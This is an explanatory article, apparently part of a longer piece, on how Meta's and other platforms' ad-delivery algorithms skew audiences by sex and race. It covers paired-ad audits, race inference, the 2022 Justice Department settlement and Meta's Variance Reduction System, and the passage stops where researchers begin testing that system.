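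For ads outside the restricted categories, advertisers can reduce a skew by splitting their budget into separate campaigns for different groups. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a state agency that was using Google Search ads to promote a website for small-business owners. The agency wanted half of its audience to be women, but between April and November 2024 Google delivered the ads disproportionately to people it had labeled male. Splitting the budget reduced the skew, though finer targeting costs more. Google also can't assign a sex to some users and doesn't let advertisers target them directly. Campaigns aimed only at men and at women would miss these users, so Corpus and Koenecke designed their split to include them.

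Lambrecht and Tucker call their own evidence about competing bids "suggestive rather than conclusive." They studied a single ad and could not see Facebook's predictions. Women may have missed the ad because they were more expensive to reach, because Facebook wrongly expected them to ignore it, or for both reasons.

### How the auction combines price and prediction

Advertisers rarely have the budget to reach everyone they target, as *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) points out. Meta's auction, which scores each ad on its bid, estimated action rate and quality, determines which of those people see the ad.

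Advertisers can set a budget and let the platform bid for them. According to Instagram, Meta bases the estimated action rate partly on what the person has done on and off its services. The quality score depends on how people have reacted to the ad, including whether they hid it, and on flaws such as too much text in the image. As more people see the ad and respond, Meta's models update both scores.

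In 2019 Facebook also told advertisers that ads cost less to deliver when it considers them more relevant to their audience. The same dollar therefore buys more views among people Facebook expects to respond.

So a skew can come from competing bids or from the platform's predictions. Corpus and Koenecke list a third source, real differences in how often groups respond to an ad. It makes sense to separate these differences from the platform's predictions, which can be wrong about a group.

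### Why researchers run ads in pairs

In their 2019 study of Facebook, Ali and colleagues found a way to hold the competing bids fixed. At the time, the US government was suing Facebook over housing ads, and Facebook said there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a role in discrimination. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which people saw millions of times.

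In this method, now called a paired-ad audit, researchers run two or more ads at the same time with the same audience and budget, and compare who sees them. If women are expensive to reach that afternoon, both ads will lose auctions for women and reach more men than they otherwise would. So if an ad for lumberjack jobs reaches 90% men and an ad for supermarket cashier jobs reaches 15%, the price of reaching women can't explain the difference. The number of women online and the advertiser's targeting can't explain it either, because they were also the same for both ads. The remaining explanation is the content of the ads and what the platform does with it.

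Ali and colleagues count only a difference between the ads as skew, so neither ad has to reach equal numbers of men and women. The price of reaching people can still affect the size of that difference. If no other advertiser wants to reach a certain woman, a slightly low estimated action rate won't matter, but if the competing bids are close, it can make the ad lose every auction for her.

In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann describe this as the only known method that isolates the role of the platform's algorithm. They say that earlier audits, including Sweeney's and the STEM test, didn't control for the other factors, so regulators couldn't rely on them to bring discrimination claims.

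Ali and colleagues also needed a rule for telling a real difference from chance. If two ads reach n₁ and n₂ people, of whom shares p₁ and p₂ are men, and p is the share of men among all of them together, they calculate

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

and call the difference significant if Z is at least 2.576 in either direction. If the platform treated both ads alike, chance would produce a value that large about 1% of the time. For two ads that reach 1,000 people each, 50% men against 45% isn't enough (Z is 2.24), but 50% against 44% is (2.69).

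### Random phone numbers and North Carolina voters

Copies of the same ad can bid against each other if they have the same audience. To prevent this, the researchers generated 20 lists of a million random but valid North American phone numbers and uploaded them to Facebook, which lets advertisers target people by their contact details. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list, so each copy of an ad could have its own random audience. The researchers repeated some of the tests on all adult users in the United States and found similar skews, so competition between their own ads probably mattered little.

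Race was harder to measure because Facebook reported the age, sex and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. North Carolina's voter records are public and list each voter's name, address and race, and often a phone number. Ali and colleagues used these records to build audiences in which a person's location revealed their race. They defined location by market area, a group of counties that receive the same television and radio stations.

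| Audience | Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | Charlotte, Greensboro and two areas around cities called Greenville |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |
| C | 900,002 white voters | 892,097 Black voters |

If Facebook reported that someone from audience A had seen the ad in Raleigh, that person was almost certainly white. The researchers couldn't assign a race to the about 10% of people reached who were outside these areas and may have moved or been traveling.

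One problem with this method is that people in Charlotte and Raleigh may differ in ways unrelated to race. Running an ad on both A and B solves this, because B swaps the two places, but running it only on C does not.

The categories were also crude. The researchers included only voters who reported their race as Black or white, who made up 93% of the file, and only users listed as male or female, so they could not detect a skew affecting anyone else.

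*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) also used place as a proxy for race, but only a few states publish voter files that record race. Elsewhere, auditors have to guess it, often from surnames and addresses. Imana and colleagues show that wrong guesses can hide a real skew. Suppose two ads reach 500 people each, and 60% of one audience and 50% of the other are Black. This difference passes the test above, with a Z of 3.18. If the auditor guesses wrong for 20% of Black people and 20% of white people, the shares will appear to be 56% and 50%. Z drops to 1.90, and the auditor reports no skew. Imana and colleagues propose correcting for this using the guessing method's known error rate.

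### Cheap ads reach more men

The first experiment tested Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation directly. Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50 and changed nothing else. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The pattern held for the phone-number audiences and for all US users.

This is good evidence that price competition alone can cause skew. An advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for sought-after users, many of whom are women, so its audience can skew male even if no one has a view about which sex the ad suits. In every later experiment, the researchers gave the ads they were comparing the same budget.

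### Pictures that people couldn't see

Next, they ran an ad about bodybuilding and an ad about cosmetics. To find out which part of an ad affected delivery, they started with almost nothing: a blank image, no text, and a link to bodybuilding.com or to the website of the fashion magazine *Elle*. Men made up 48% of the first ad's audience and 40% of the second's. Adding the text or the headline made little difference, but adding the picture changed the shares to 91% and 5%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the bodybuilding ad's average as "over 75%" men, so 91% is toward the high end.)

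When the researchers combined the picture from one ad with the text from the other, the skew shrank. The ad with the bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split between men and women, while the ad with the cosmetics picture and bodybuilding text still went mostly to women. The text therefore affected who saw the ad, but less than the picture did.

The skew was present from the start of each run, before many people could have reacted to the ads. The researchers let both ads run for 6 hours and 32 minutes, then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Men's and women's click rates hadn't changed significantly, so a change in clicking is unlikely to explain the reversal.

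This suggested that Facebook's software was examining the pictures itself. To check, the researchers took five pictures they expected to appeal to men and five they expected to appeal to women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The copies looked like blank white squares to users, but the original picture was still in the file. The researchers ran the ten visible pictures, the ten invisible ones and five truly blank images at the same time, with the same words and link.

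| Kind of picture | Men in the audience, phone-number lists | Men in the audience, all US users |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 43% | 58% |
| Stereotypically female | 39% | 44% |

Delivery of the ads with invisible pictures was statistically indistinguishable from delivery of the ads with visible ones. People couldn't respond to pictures they couldn't see, so the difference in delivery between the ads with invisible pictures must have come from software that processed the image files.

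The gap here was much smaller than the one between the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads, possibly because the researchers asked for reach instead of clicks. They couldn't ask for clicks because Facebook then automatically raised the contrast and made the hidden pictures visible. A skew still appeared, even though they had asked Facebook only to show the ads to as many people as possible.

The transparency test rules out people's reactions to these particular ads as the cause, but not the influence of earlier data. Facebook's software had presumably learned from past behavior that men respond to certain kinds of pictures, which may have been true. Ali and colleagues couldn't see inside the system and say they don't know how the classification works, but they showed that the platform decided who should see an ad partly by analyzing its picture, before anyone had clicked.

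### Music and jobs

The researchers turned to ads in which everything could vary, as it does in real advertising. They began with three ads for lists of the year's best albums, all aimed at audience C. White users made up 45% of the people who saw the ad for the general list, 80% for the country music list and 13% for the hip-hop list. Few people would object to these differences, and the system was arguably doing what it should.

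The researchers created job ads for eleven occupations, ranging from medicine, law and AI development to cleaning, logging, taxi driving and supermarket work. Each ad linked to real listings. Because pictures had a strong effect, they made five versions for each job, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no person. They ran all 55 ads for 24 hours with the same audience and bidding strategy, and asked Facebook to optimize each one for clicks.

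In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% men and 72% white for the lumber ads, 85% women for the supermarket ads, and 75% Black for the taxi ads. The audience for the janitor ads was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black. Most of the differences between jobs remained significant after the researchers tightened their test to account for all 55 possible pairs of the eleven jobs, so these figures weren't just a result of picking the most striking comparisons.

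The gender figures are more convincing than the race figures. The job ads ran only on audience C, in which all the white voters lived in one set of market areas and all the Black voters in another. If people around Charlotte were more interested in driving taxis than people around Raleigh, the difference would look racial. The platform would still be choosing to show more taxi ads to the Black voters in this audience, but possibly because of where they lived rather than their race.

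These were also only a few ads from one advertiser. Ali and colleagues warn that other ads for lumberjacks might not reach the same kind of audience. Their results also cannot show whether the platform was following differences in job qualifications or in past clicks.

The numbers are also old. According to Search Engine Land's *Inside Meta’s AI-driven advertising system*, Meta has since rebuilt its advertising system around new AI models, including one called Andromeda. The same 55 ads might get quite different percentages today.

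Skew in job ads matters more than skew in music ads because US law prohibits discrimination in advertising jobs, housing and credit. Ali and colleagues call the skew "potentially discriminatory in a legal sense" but don't claim it broke the law. Their results helped lead to a government case against Meta, which the company settled in 2022.

They also point out that online ads leave people with less choice than older media did. A woman who wonders what is advertised to men can buy a men's magazine, but on Facebook she has no easy way to find the lumber ads she wasn't shown, or even to learn that they exist. Facebook's reports would have shown the employer that few women saw the ad, but not any difference by race.

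### Houses and apartments

The housing ads were the most careful test of race. Ali and colleagues ran separate ads for cheap homes to buy, cheap homes to rent, luxury homes to buy and luxury homes to rent in North Carolina. A fifth ad, unrelated to housing, linked to Google. Each ad ran for 12 hours on audience A and again on audience B, which canceled out differences between the two sets of places.

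White users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap homes to buy. There was little skew by gender.

These results also show why one ad isn't enough. Half of the voters on each list were white, but the ad for luxury rentals reached an audience that was only 27% white. The ad that just linked to Google reached a similar audience, perhaps because Facebook had matched more of the Black voters to accounts or because more of them were online that day. Compared with that baseline, the ad for cheap homes to buy reached unusually many white users, though its audience was split almost evenly. Without the baseline, a researcher would have missed this skew and wrongly concluded that the luxury rental ad was skewed toward Black users.

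By the time the study came out, Facebook had agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. The skew in these experiments arose without such targeting, so the new rules wouldn't have prevented it. Ali and colleagues argue that the rules could even increase the influence of delivery, because advertisers who can't narrow their audience leave more of the choice to the platform. Their test with invisible pictures gives this some support. The gap between the male and female pictures was 4 percentage points when the platform chose from the phone-number lists, and 14 points when it could choose from every adult user in the country.

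## Follow-up audits that tested other explanations

Ali and colleagues found that Facebook showed lumber jobs mostly to men and supermarket jobs mostly to women. But the two jobs call for different skills, so if more of the men in the audience had worked as loggers, Facebook could argue that it was finding qualified people, and a court might take that into account. Imana and colleagues read Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, as letting employers show a preference based on "bona fide occupational qualifications", meaning requirements a person must meet to do the job.

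### Jobs with the same requirements

For their 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues looked for pairs of employers that wanted similar workers but already had different ones.

| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
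| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewelry stores) |

The Domino's figure comes from a British company report, so it may not describe drivers in North Carolina, where the researchers advertised.

Someone who can deliver pizza for Domino's can probably deliver groceries for Instacart too. If 60% of the qualified people online that day are men, a platform that selects only for qualifications should show both companies' job ads to audiences that are about 60% men. The researchers didn't need to know the real percentage, because they compared the two ads with each other. If the Domino's ad reaches a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, qualifications can't explain the difference.

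The researchers ran each pair of ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three audiences and a budget of $50 per ad. The pictures showed a company logo or an office. The researchers asked both platforms to optimize for conversions, since most employers want applicants rather than viewers. LinkedIn doesn't report the sex of the people who see an ad, so they used voter records to build audiences in which all the men lived in one half of North Carolina's counties and all the women in the other half.

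On Facebook, all nine trials showed a significant skew. Domino's ads reached a larger share of men than Instacart's did, and Netflix's ads reached a larger share of women than Nvidia's did. For the sales jobs, the test statistic was at least 11 in every trial, against a significance threshold of 1.96.

On LinkedIn, only one of the nine trials crossed the threshold, and only narrowly. A platform with no skew would produce at least one such result in nine trials about 37% of the time. The paper calls the direction of the skew in that trial surprising, but describes it as more women seeing the jewelry ad, which is the expected direction.

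The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence than the Facebook one. LinkedIn hides the county when two or fewer people there have seen an ad, so the researchers could not assign a sex to 31% to 44% of the views in one set of trials. In that set, men made up 51% of the Domino's audience and 46% of the Instacart audience. The gap was in the expected direction, but with so few people it would have needed to be about 6.5 points to be significant. LinkedIn may have a small skew that this audit missed.

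Imana and colleagues then repeated the Facebook trials with reach as the objective. For every pair of jobs, the gap between the two ads was smaller under reach than under conversions. Seven of the nine reach trials still showed a significant skew. The exceptions were one trial for drivers and one for sales associates.

If an advertiser asks for conversions and the ad goes mostly to men, the platform can say it did what the advertiser wanted. An advertiser who asks for reach hasn't requested anything that favors either sex, so Imana and colleagues hold the platform responsible for any skew that remains. They add that the platform bears some responsibility even when the advertiser asks for conversions, because it designs the system and knew these were job ads.

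The pairing controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may prefer the Instacart job to the Domino's job, perhaps because of its hours, and a platform could learn this from their clicks. The audit therefore rules out qualifications as an explanation for the skew, but it doesn't show that Facebook's predictions were wrong.

### College ads and race

The same researchers next tested whether the skew was confined to jobs and housing. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, they paired for-profit colleges with public ones. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. The colleges in the first three pairs all offered part-time degrees online, so a student's location mattered less. They all admitted more than half of their applicants except Monroe College, which admitted 49%.

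| For-profit college (Black share of students) | Public college (Black share of students) | Tests with a significant skew |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer University (79%) | Colorado State University (7%) | 2 of 2 |
| American InterContinental University (29%) | Fort Hays State University (2%) | 1 of 2 |
| Monroe College (42%) | Arizona State University (7%) | 2 of 2 |

The ads ran on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024. For the tests in the table, the two ads in each pair had the same headline except for the college's name, and each showed a picture of a campus or a logo. The audience was half Black and half white, and the researchers ran every pair twice, swapping which places the Black and white voters were drawn from. In all six tests, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad. The skew was smallest for the two colleges whose student bodies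 differed least.

Next, the researchers used pictures from the colleges' own ads. The for-profit colleges' ads showed more Black faces and the public colleges' ads showed more white faces, so the researchers picked one typical picture for each college. The skew grew for all three pairs. For Strayer and Colorado State, the gap was 7 percentage points in one test with neutral pictures and 11 points in one test with the colleges' own pictures. The colleges chose those pictures, so they share responsibility for the increase.

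They also advertised three universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment: DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser. DeVry's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. In all three pairs, the ad for the school that had faced scrutiny reached an audience with a larger share of Black people, and the difference was significant in two of them.

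Students at for-profit colleges tend to earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere, so ads for these colleges may harm the people who see them, whereas job ads disadvantage the people who don't. A college that had stopped aiming its ads at Black people could still reach them disproportionately without knowing it. Meta has since been sued over college ads.

An additional experiment in Florida and North Carolina gave another reason to compare ads only in pairs. The same for-profit ad reached an audience that was about 52% Black in one version and 70% Black in the version with the states swapped.

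### The same ad with a different face

The words of an ad, or the job it offers, might matter more than the person in the picture. The test with invisible pictures showed that Facebook's software analyzes images, but it didn't isolate the effect of a face. In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) kept an ad's words and link the same and changed only the face.

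Researchers bought 100 stock photographs, five for each combination of two races, two sexes and five age groups, and put them in an ad for a guide to careers in project management. The audience was 73.8% Black when the photograph showed a Black person and 56.3% Black when it showed a white person.

Stock photographs also differ in clothing, lighting and expression. To remove these differences, the researchers used StyleGAN 2, a later version of the face generator behind PULSE. They made five imaginary people and altered each one's apparent race, sex and age while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. Among users under 45, ads with Black adult faces reached an audience that was 81% Black, and ads with white adult faces reached one that was 50% Black. Averaged over all ages, the difference was about 23 percentage points, close to the 25 points for stock photographs with the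 same age limit. The control was imperfect because making a face look more female also tended to give it a bigger smile.

Facebook didn't simply show people ads picturing people like themselves. In the first stock-photo test, the audience for pictures of women was no more female than the audience for pictures of men. Pictures of children went mostly to women (59.4%), while pictures of teenage girls went mostly to men (56.6%). Men over 55 saw a disproportionate number of the ads with younger women. Kaplan and colleagues think the pattern for children reflects women's greater past engagement with such ads.

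They then placed the generated faces on backgrounds for the same eleven occupations that Ali and colleagues had advertised. A Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 10.5 percentage points on average, less than half the effect in the earlier ads. The increase was 14.1 points for women's faces and 7.0 for men's. The lumber ad's audience was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man's face and 28% Black when it showed a white man's. The sex of the face had no significant effect on how many women saw a job ad.

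The occupation still had a large effect on who saw an ad, and Kaplan and colleagues didn't vary the wording separately, so their results can't show whether wording or faces matter more. But they show that changing only the face can change who sees an ad. Employers can't target job ads by race on Facebook, but an employer whose ads always picture white men may reach fewer Black applicants. An employer that wants a more diverse workforce can use the same effect deliberately when it chooses pictures.

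### When auditors have to guess race

The usual way to guess race from surnames and addresses, when voter records don't list it, is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

In their work on inferred demographics, Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters and labeled people Black if the estimated probability was above 50%. About 47% of the people labeled Black were white, and 3% belonged to other groups. Of the people labeled white, about 14% were Black.

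At these error rates, wrong guesses can hide even a large skew. Suppose an auditor builds an audience of 5,000 people labeled Black and 5,000 labeled white. The platform shows a neutral ad to 6.5% of everyone, and a job ad to 5.2% of Black people and 7.8% of everyone else. With perfect labels, the auditor would find that the neutral ad's audience was 50% Black and the job ad's only 40%, a clear difference (Z is 3.6). With the guessed labels, the job ad appears to reach 325 Black people and 372 white people, or 47% and 53%. Z falls to 1.2, so the auditor reports no skew.

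Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, wrong guesses about race can shrink a measured skew but can't create one. If the platform treats both ads alike, the mislabeled people see both ads at the same rates, so the errors cancel out. If it doesn't, each labeled group contains both Black and white people, so the measured percentages are closer together than the true ones. Finding a skew with guessed race is therefore stronger evidence than finding none.

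They simulated audits with an audience of 10,000, of whom about 650 see each ad. In the simulated skews, the platform cut Black people's chance of seeing the ad by 8% to 26% and raised white people's chance by the same amount. An auditor who ignored the labeling errors missed skews throughout that range. Their correction, which uses the known error rates to work backward from the platform's reported counts, detected them. Larger audiences also helped, as did a stricter cutoff for assigning a race, although that cutoff excludes people whose names and addresses are less distinctive.

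The proof assumes that delivery depends on people's actual race. If delivery depended instead on neighborhood, which BISG also uses, the errors might not follow the pattern the proof relies on. The correction also treats the error rates as known exactly, and the researchers tested it only on simulated ads.

Ordinary advertisers usually have to rely on the platform's labels, whose accuracy is uncertain. Corpus and Koenecke note that buying labels from data brokers may be no better, since earlier tests found some brokers less accurate than a coin flip. They also point out that unlabeled users are more likely to be poor or nonbinary. An audit that excludes them can miss a skew against them even if every label it uses is correct.

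### Whether past clicks are to blame

All of these results are consistent with blaming the data. Facebook's software learned from people's past behavior, so if men clicked on lumber ads and women clicked on pictures of children, it learned those patterns. If the records had contained no such patterns, the software would have had nothing to act on, so the data counts as a cause by the test of changing one part and holding the others fixed.

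The college ads fit this view best. For-profit colleges spent years aiming their advertising at racial minorities. Meta's system considers how a user and similar users have interacted with colleges, so a Black user may get a high score for a for-profit college because such colleges once advertised to other Black people. The auditors don't rule this out. In the 2021 study of job ads, Imana and colleagues list both biased training data and optimization for engagement as possible sources of the skew.

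A record of who clicked doesn't by itself keep an ad from anyone. If women click on lumber ads half as often as men, the platform could still show the ad to every woman, to equal shares of women and men, or to no women. Women miss the ad only when the platform uses the record to choose the ad's audience and the objective rewards it for choosing the people most likely to click. This is why, in the earlier example, a gap of 0.2 percentage points in click rates could keep a job ad from every woman.

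The simulation by Baumann and colleagues supports this reply most clearly, because its platform showed the ad unequally even with perfect predictions. They attribute the unfairness to platforms' "efficiency-driven operations aimed at maximizing their utility".

Imana and colleagues' comparison of reach and conversions on Facebook provides some evidence from a real platform. The advertiser's choice of goal is one of the few parts of the objective that an outsider can change. The skew was larger when they asked for conversions, although Facebook presumably had much the same records of past behavior in both sets of trials. The evidence is only suggestive, because they ran the two sets at different times and with different audiences. The skew that remained under reach is also hard to interpret, because Meta's auction scores an ad's quality as well as its estimated action rate, and outsiders can't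 tell how much either score mattered once the goal was reach.

Still, the reply doesn't rule out the data as the cause, because no dataset harms anyone until somebody uses it, whether it is a click log or a collection of mostly white faces. The test is whether better data would have changed the outcome, which depends on whether the patterns in the records are true. More accurate records won't help women if men really are more likely to click on a lumber ad. But if men and women are equally interested and the records wrongly suggest otherwise, correcting them would remove the skew without changing the objective.

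The college ads may fit neither description. Black users may really be more likely to click on an ad for a for-profit college, partly because years of advertising made those colleges familiar to them. In that case the records are accurate, but past ad targeting and delivery helped produce the behavior they record. Collecting more of the same data would preserve the pattern, and each new round of ads could strengthen it.

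### What outside audits can't separate

Paired ads let an auditor distinguish the platform's choices from the advertiser's, but not the effect of the platform's data from that of its objective, because both ads go through the same system, with the same training records and rule for picking a winner. The auditor sees only how many people in each group saw each ad, and Meta doesn't disclose the scores that led to those numbers.

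To go further, researchers would need access that only the platform can give:

| Access | What it would tell researchers |
|---|---|
| The bid, estimated action rate and quality score for each eligible person | Which part of the auction the skew comes from |
| Clicks from a small random group of users who see the ad whatever their scores | Whether the predictions are accurate for each sex and race |
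| The ability to rerun the same auctions with the same predictions but a different objective | How much of the skew depends on the objective |
| The ability to retrain the model on altered records and keep the objective | How much of the skew depends on the data |

The scores alone might show that Facebook expected fewer women to click on the lumber ad, but not whether that prediction was right. The clicks already in the log can't establish this either, because they come mostly from people the system chose to show the ad to. Showing ads to a random group avoids this problem, but some people will see ads they probably don't want.

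*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* proposes that platforms give researchers a standard way to access the outputs of their algorithms while protecting users' privacy. That access could include the scores, but it would not necessarily let researchers change the objective or retrain the model. In the 2021 study, Imana and colleagues discuss a cooperative audit, in which the company knows about the investigation and grants special access under rules that protect the auditor's independence. They worry that some advertisers would pose as auditors to gain an advantage. Platforms have occasionally let a few selected researchers study their algorithms from the inside, but only in close collaboration with the platform and without a guarantee of full independence.

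## Legal findings against Meta and the court-supervised correction

Researchers who buy ads can't make a platform change its objective, but governments sometimes can. In June 2022 Meta settled a US discrimination case by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads, and researchers later ran the same ads with and without the new system. The legal cases show whom regulators and courts hold responsible for skewed ad delivery, but the corrections reveal more about its causes because each one changed part of the system and left the rest mostly unchanged.

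### What Meta had to answer for

The American case began with the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which investigated Facebook and charged it with discrimination. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so HUD passed the matter to the Justice Department, which sued on June 21, 2022. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes this as its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. The department made three allegations:

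- Meta encouraged advertisers to use race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics to decide who was eligible to see housing ads.
- Meta offered a tool that found users who resembled the people on an advertiser's list, and the tool's algorithm could consider protected characteristics.
- Meta's delivery system relied partly on protected characteristics to choose which eligible users saw an ad.

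Advertisers share the responsibility for targeting, but Meta alone runs the delivery system.

The department argued that Meta classified users by protected characteristics and designed algorithms that relied on them, which would be disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. It also claimed disparate impact, which doesn't require intent: a practice can be illegal because it affects one group differently without a good enough reason. A court could rule on either claim without deciding whether a skew started in the click records or in the rule that picks the winning ad.

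No court ruled on whether the three practices were illegal. HUD had concluded that all three violated the law, but Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022), and the two sides announced a settlement the day the department sued. Meta paid $115,054, which was the largest penalty the law allowed but trivial for the company. The more important terms required Meta to withdraw the tool for finding similar users and build a system that reduced differences by sex and race in who saw housing ads. If the department had found the new system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the case would have gone ahead.

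A newer case in Washington, D.C., concerns only ad delivery. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that Meta steers for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users, the pattern that Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found in their audit of college ads. Judge Yvonne Williams denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case on July 24, 2025, according to ECBAWM (2025), one of the law firms representing the center. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law.

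Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports that the court called the allegations "archetypal" discrimination claims. If the Equal Rights Center proves them, Meta's conduct would be both disparate treatment and disparate impact under the D.C. Human Rights Act. Meta could also be liable for deceiving its users, because it tells them it picks the ads most relevant to them as individuals. The ruling let the case continue but did not find that Meta had done any of this. Brody formerly led the legal team that developed the case, so he isn't a neutral observer.

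Brody says Meta's defense is that it gives people the most relevant ads and that any discrepancies even out at scale. He answers with a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railroads, which held that "it is no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service" that people like him are served on average. By the same reasoning, a platform couldn't excuse a skew by showing that its click predictions for women or Black users are accurate on average, so the defense that the data are true would fail. But the decision applied a law about railroads, and a court may not accept Brody's analogy to ads.

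Two European equality bodies have found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Facebook users. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reached this conclusion in February 2025. France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, reached a similar one in October 2025 and called it indirect discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness had prompted both decisions by buying job ads, leaving Facebook to decide who saw them, and finding that some went mostly to men and others mostly to women. Both bodies held Meta responsible for how its system distributed the ads when the advertiser had not asked for either sex. Their decisions don't bind Meta as a court judgment would, and Meta rejected the French one.

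### Removing demographic inputs

Facebook made its first correction before any of these rulings, and it did so by changing the data. Its Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of their customers and have Facebook find similar users. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook replaced the tool for housing, job and credit ads with Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way but without demographic inputs such as age and sex.

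For a while Facebook offered both versions, so researchers could give each the same list and compare the results. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues did this in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022) and found that the new version's audiences were still biased. Imana, Shen and colleagues cite this in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) as evidence that a company's settlement commitments don't guarantee fair delivery.

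An invented example shows why removing inputs such as sex can fail to prevent bias. Suppose an advertiser's list is 90% women, and 60% of women but only 10% of men follow a certain page. About 55% of the people on the list follow the page, compared with 35% of a population that is half men and half women. A program looking for similar users in that population will therefore favor the page's followers, 86% of whom are women. The program favors women even though it has no data on anyone's sex, because its task is to find people similar to those on a mostly female list.

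Here the engineers changed the data but kept the objective, and the bias remained. The data could still be partly responsible, since the remaining inputs revealed who was a woman. But removing every input correlated with sex would remove nearly everything that makes the tool useful.

The Justice Department described Special Ad Audiences as a new name for the old tool and alleged that its algorithm discriminated by race and sex. Meta explained in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for Housing, Employment, and Credit Advertisers* (2022) that the tool had been "an early way to address concerns" and that the company was moving on to newer methods. In August 2022, Meta stopped advertisers from creating these audiences, and in October it began pausing the remaining ads using them. The settlement covered only housing, but Meta withdrew the tool for job and credit ads too.

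### Adjusting the bids

The newer method is the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which corrects the outcome instead of the inputs. Meta launched it for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to US job and credit ads that October, according to Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. It works as follows:

1. The advertiser declares that an ad is about housing, and the ad starts running normally.
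2. Once enough people have seen the ad, the system estimates the sex and race of its audience. Sex comes from what users have told Meta. Race comes from BISG, the method that guesses it from surnames and addresses.
3. The system compares this audience with the people who were eligible to see the ad.
4. When the ad next competes for someone's attention, a machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid, depending on which choice is more likely to bring the two audiences closer together.
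5. The system keeps measuring and adjusting for as long as the ad runs.

Imana and colleagues give the formula for the score that decides Meta's auctions:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The VRS multiplies the bid by another number. Suppose the bid for an apartment ad is 50 cents per click, and Meta predicts a 2% chance that a certain woman will click on it. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 1 cent and loses to a competitor worth 1.1 cents. If the VRS raises the bid by 20% because women are underrepresented in the ad's audience, the ad is worth 1.2 cents and wins, although Meta's prediction is still 2%.

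So the VRS changes the objective without changing the click predictions. Unlike an ordinary auction, it checks the race of an ad's audience, but it uses this information to monitor the result. The model that sets the multiplier receives a numerical summary of the potential viewer and the latest measurement of the gap, but not any individual's race or sex.

Meta calls that gap the variance. (It isn't the variance of ordinary statistics.) To calculate it, one takes each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's actual views, finds the difference between the two, adds up the differences while ignoring their signs, and divides by two:

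variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and men get 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to close the gap. For race, the sum has four terms, one each for Black, Hispanic, white and all other users.

Meta calculates the eligible shares by weighting each person by the number of ads they saw on its platforms in the last 30 days, so people who rarely open Facebook count very little. If an advertiser targets 100 men who each saw 40 ads and 100 women who each saw 60, the target is 60% women. Because the advertiser's targeting defines who is eligible, the VRS doesn't correct any imbalance in the list the advertiser uploads.

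Meta and the Justice Department agreed on how many housing ads had to stay below a given variance:

| Variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026.

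### The same ad with and without the correction

Imana and colleagues found a simple way to switch the system on and off. Meta applies the VRS to any ad that an advertiser declares to be about housing, and doesn't seem to reject other ads that carry the label by mistake. So the researchers took ads that had nothing to do with housing and ran each one twice, once with the housing label and once without it. (Running a real housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules.)

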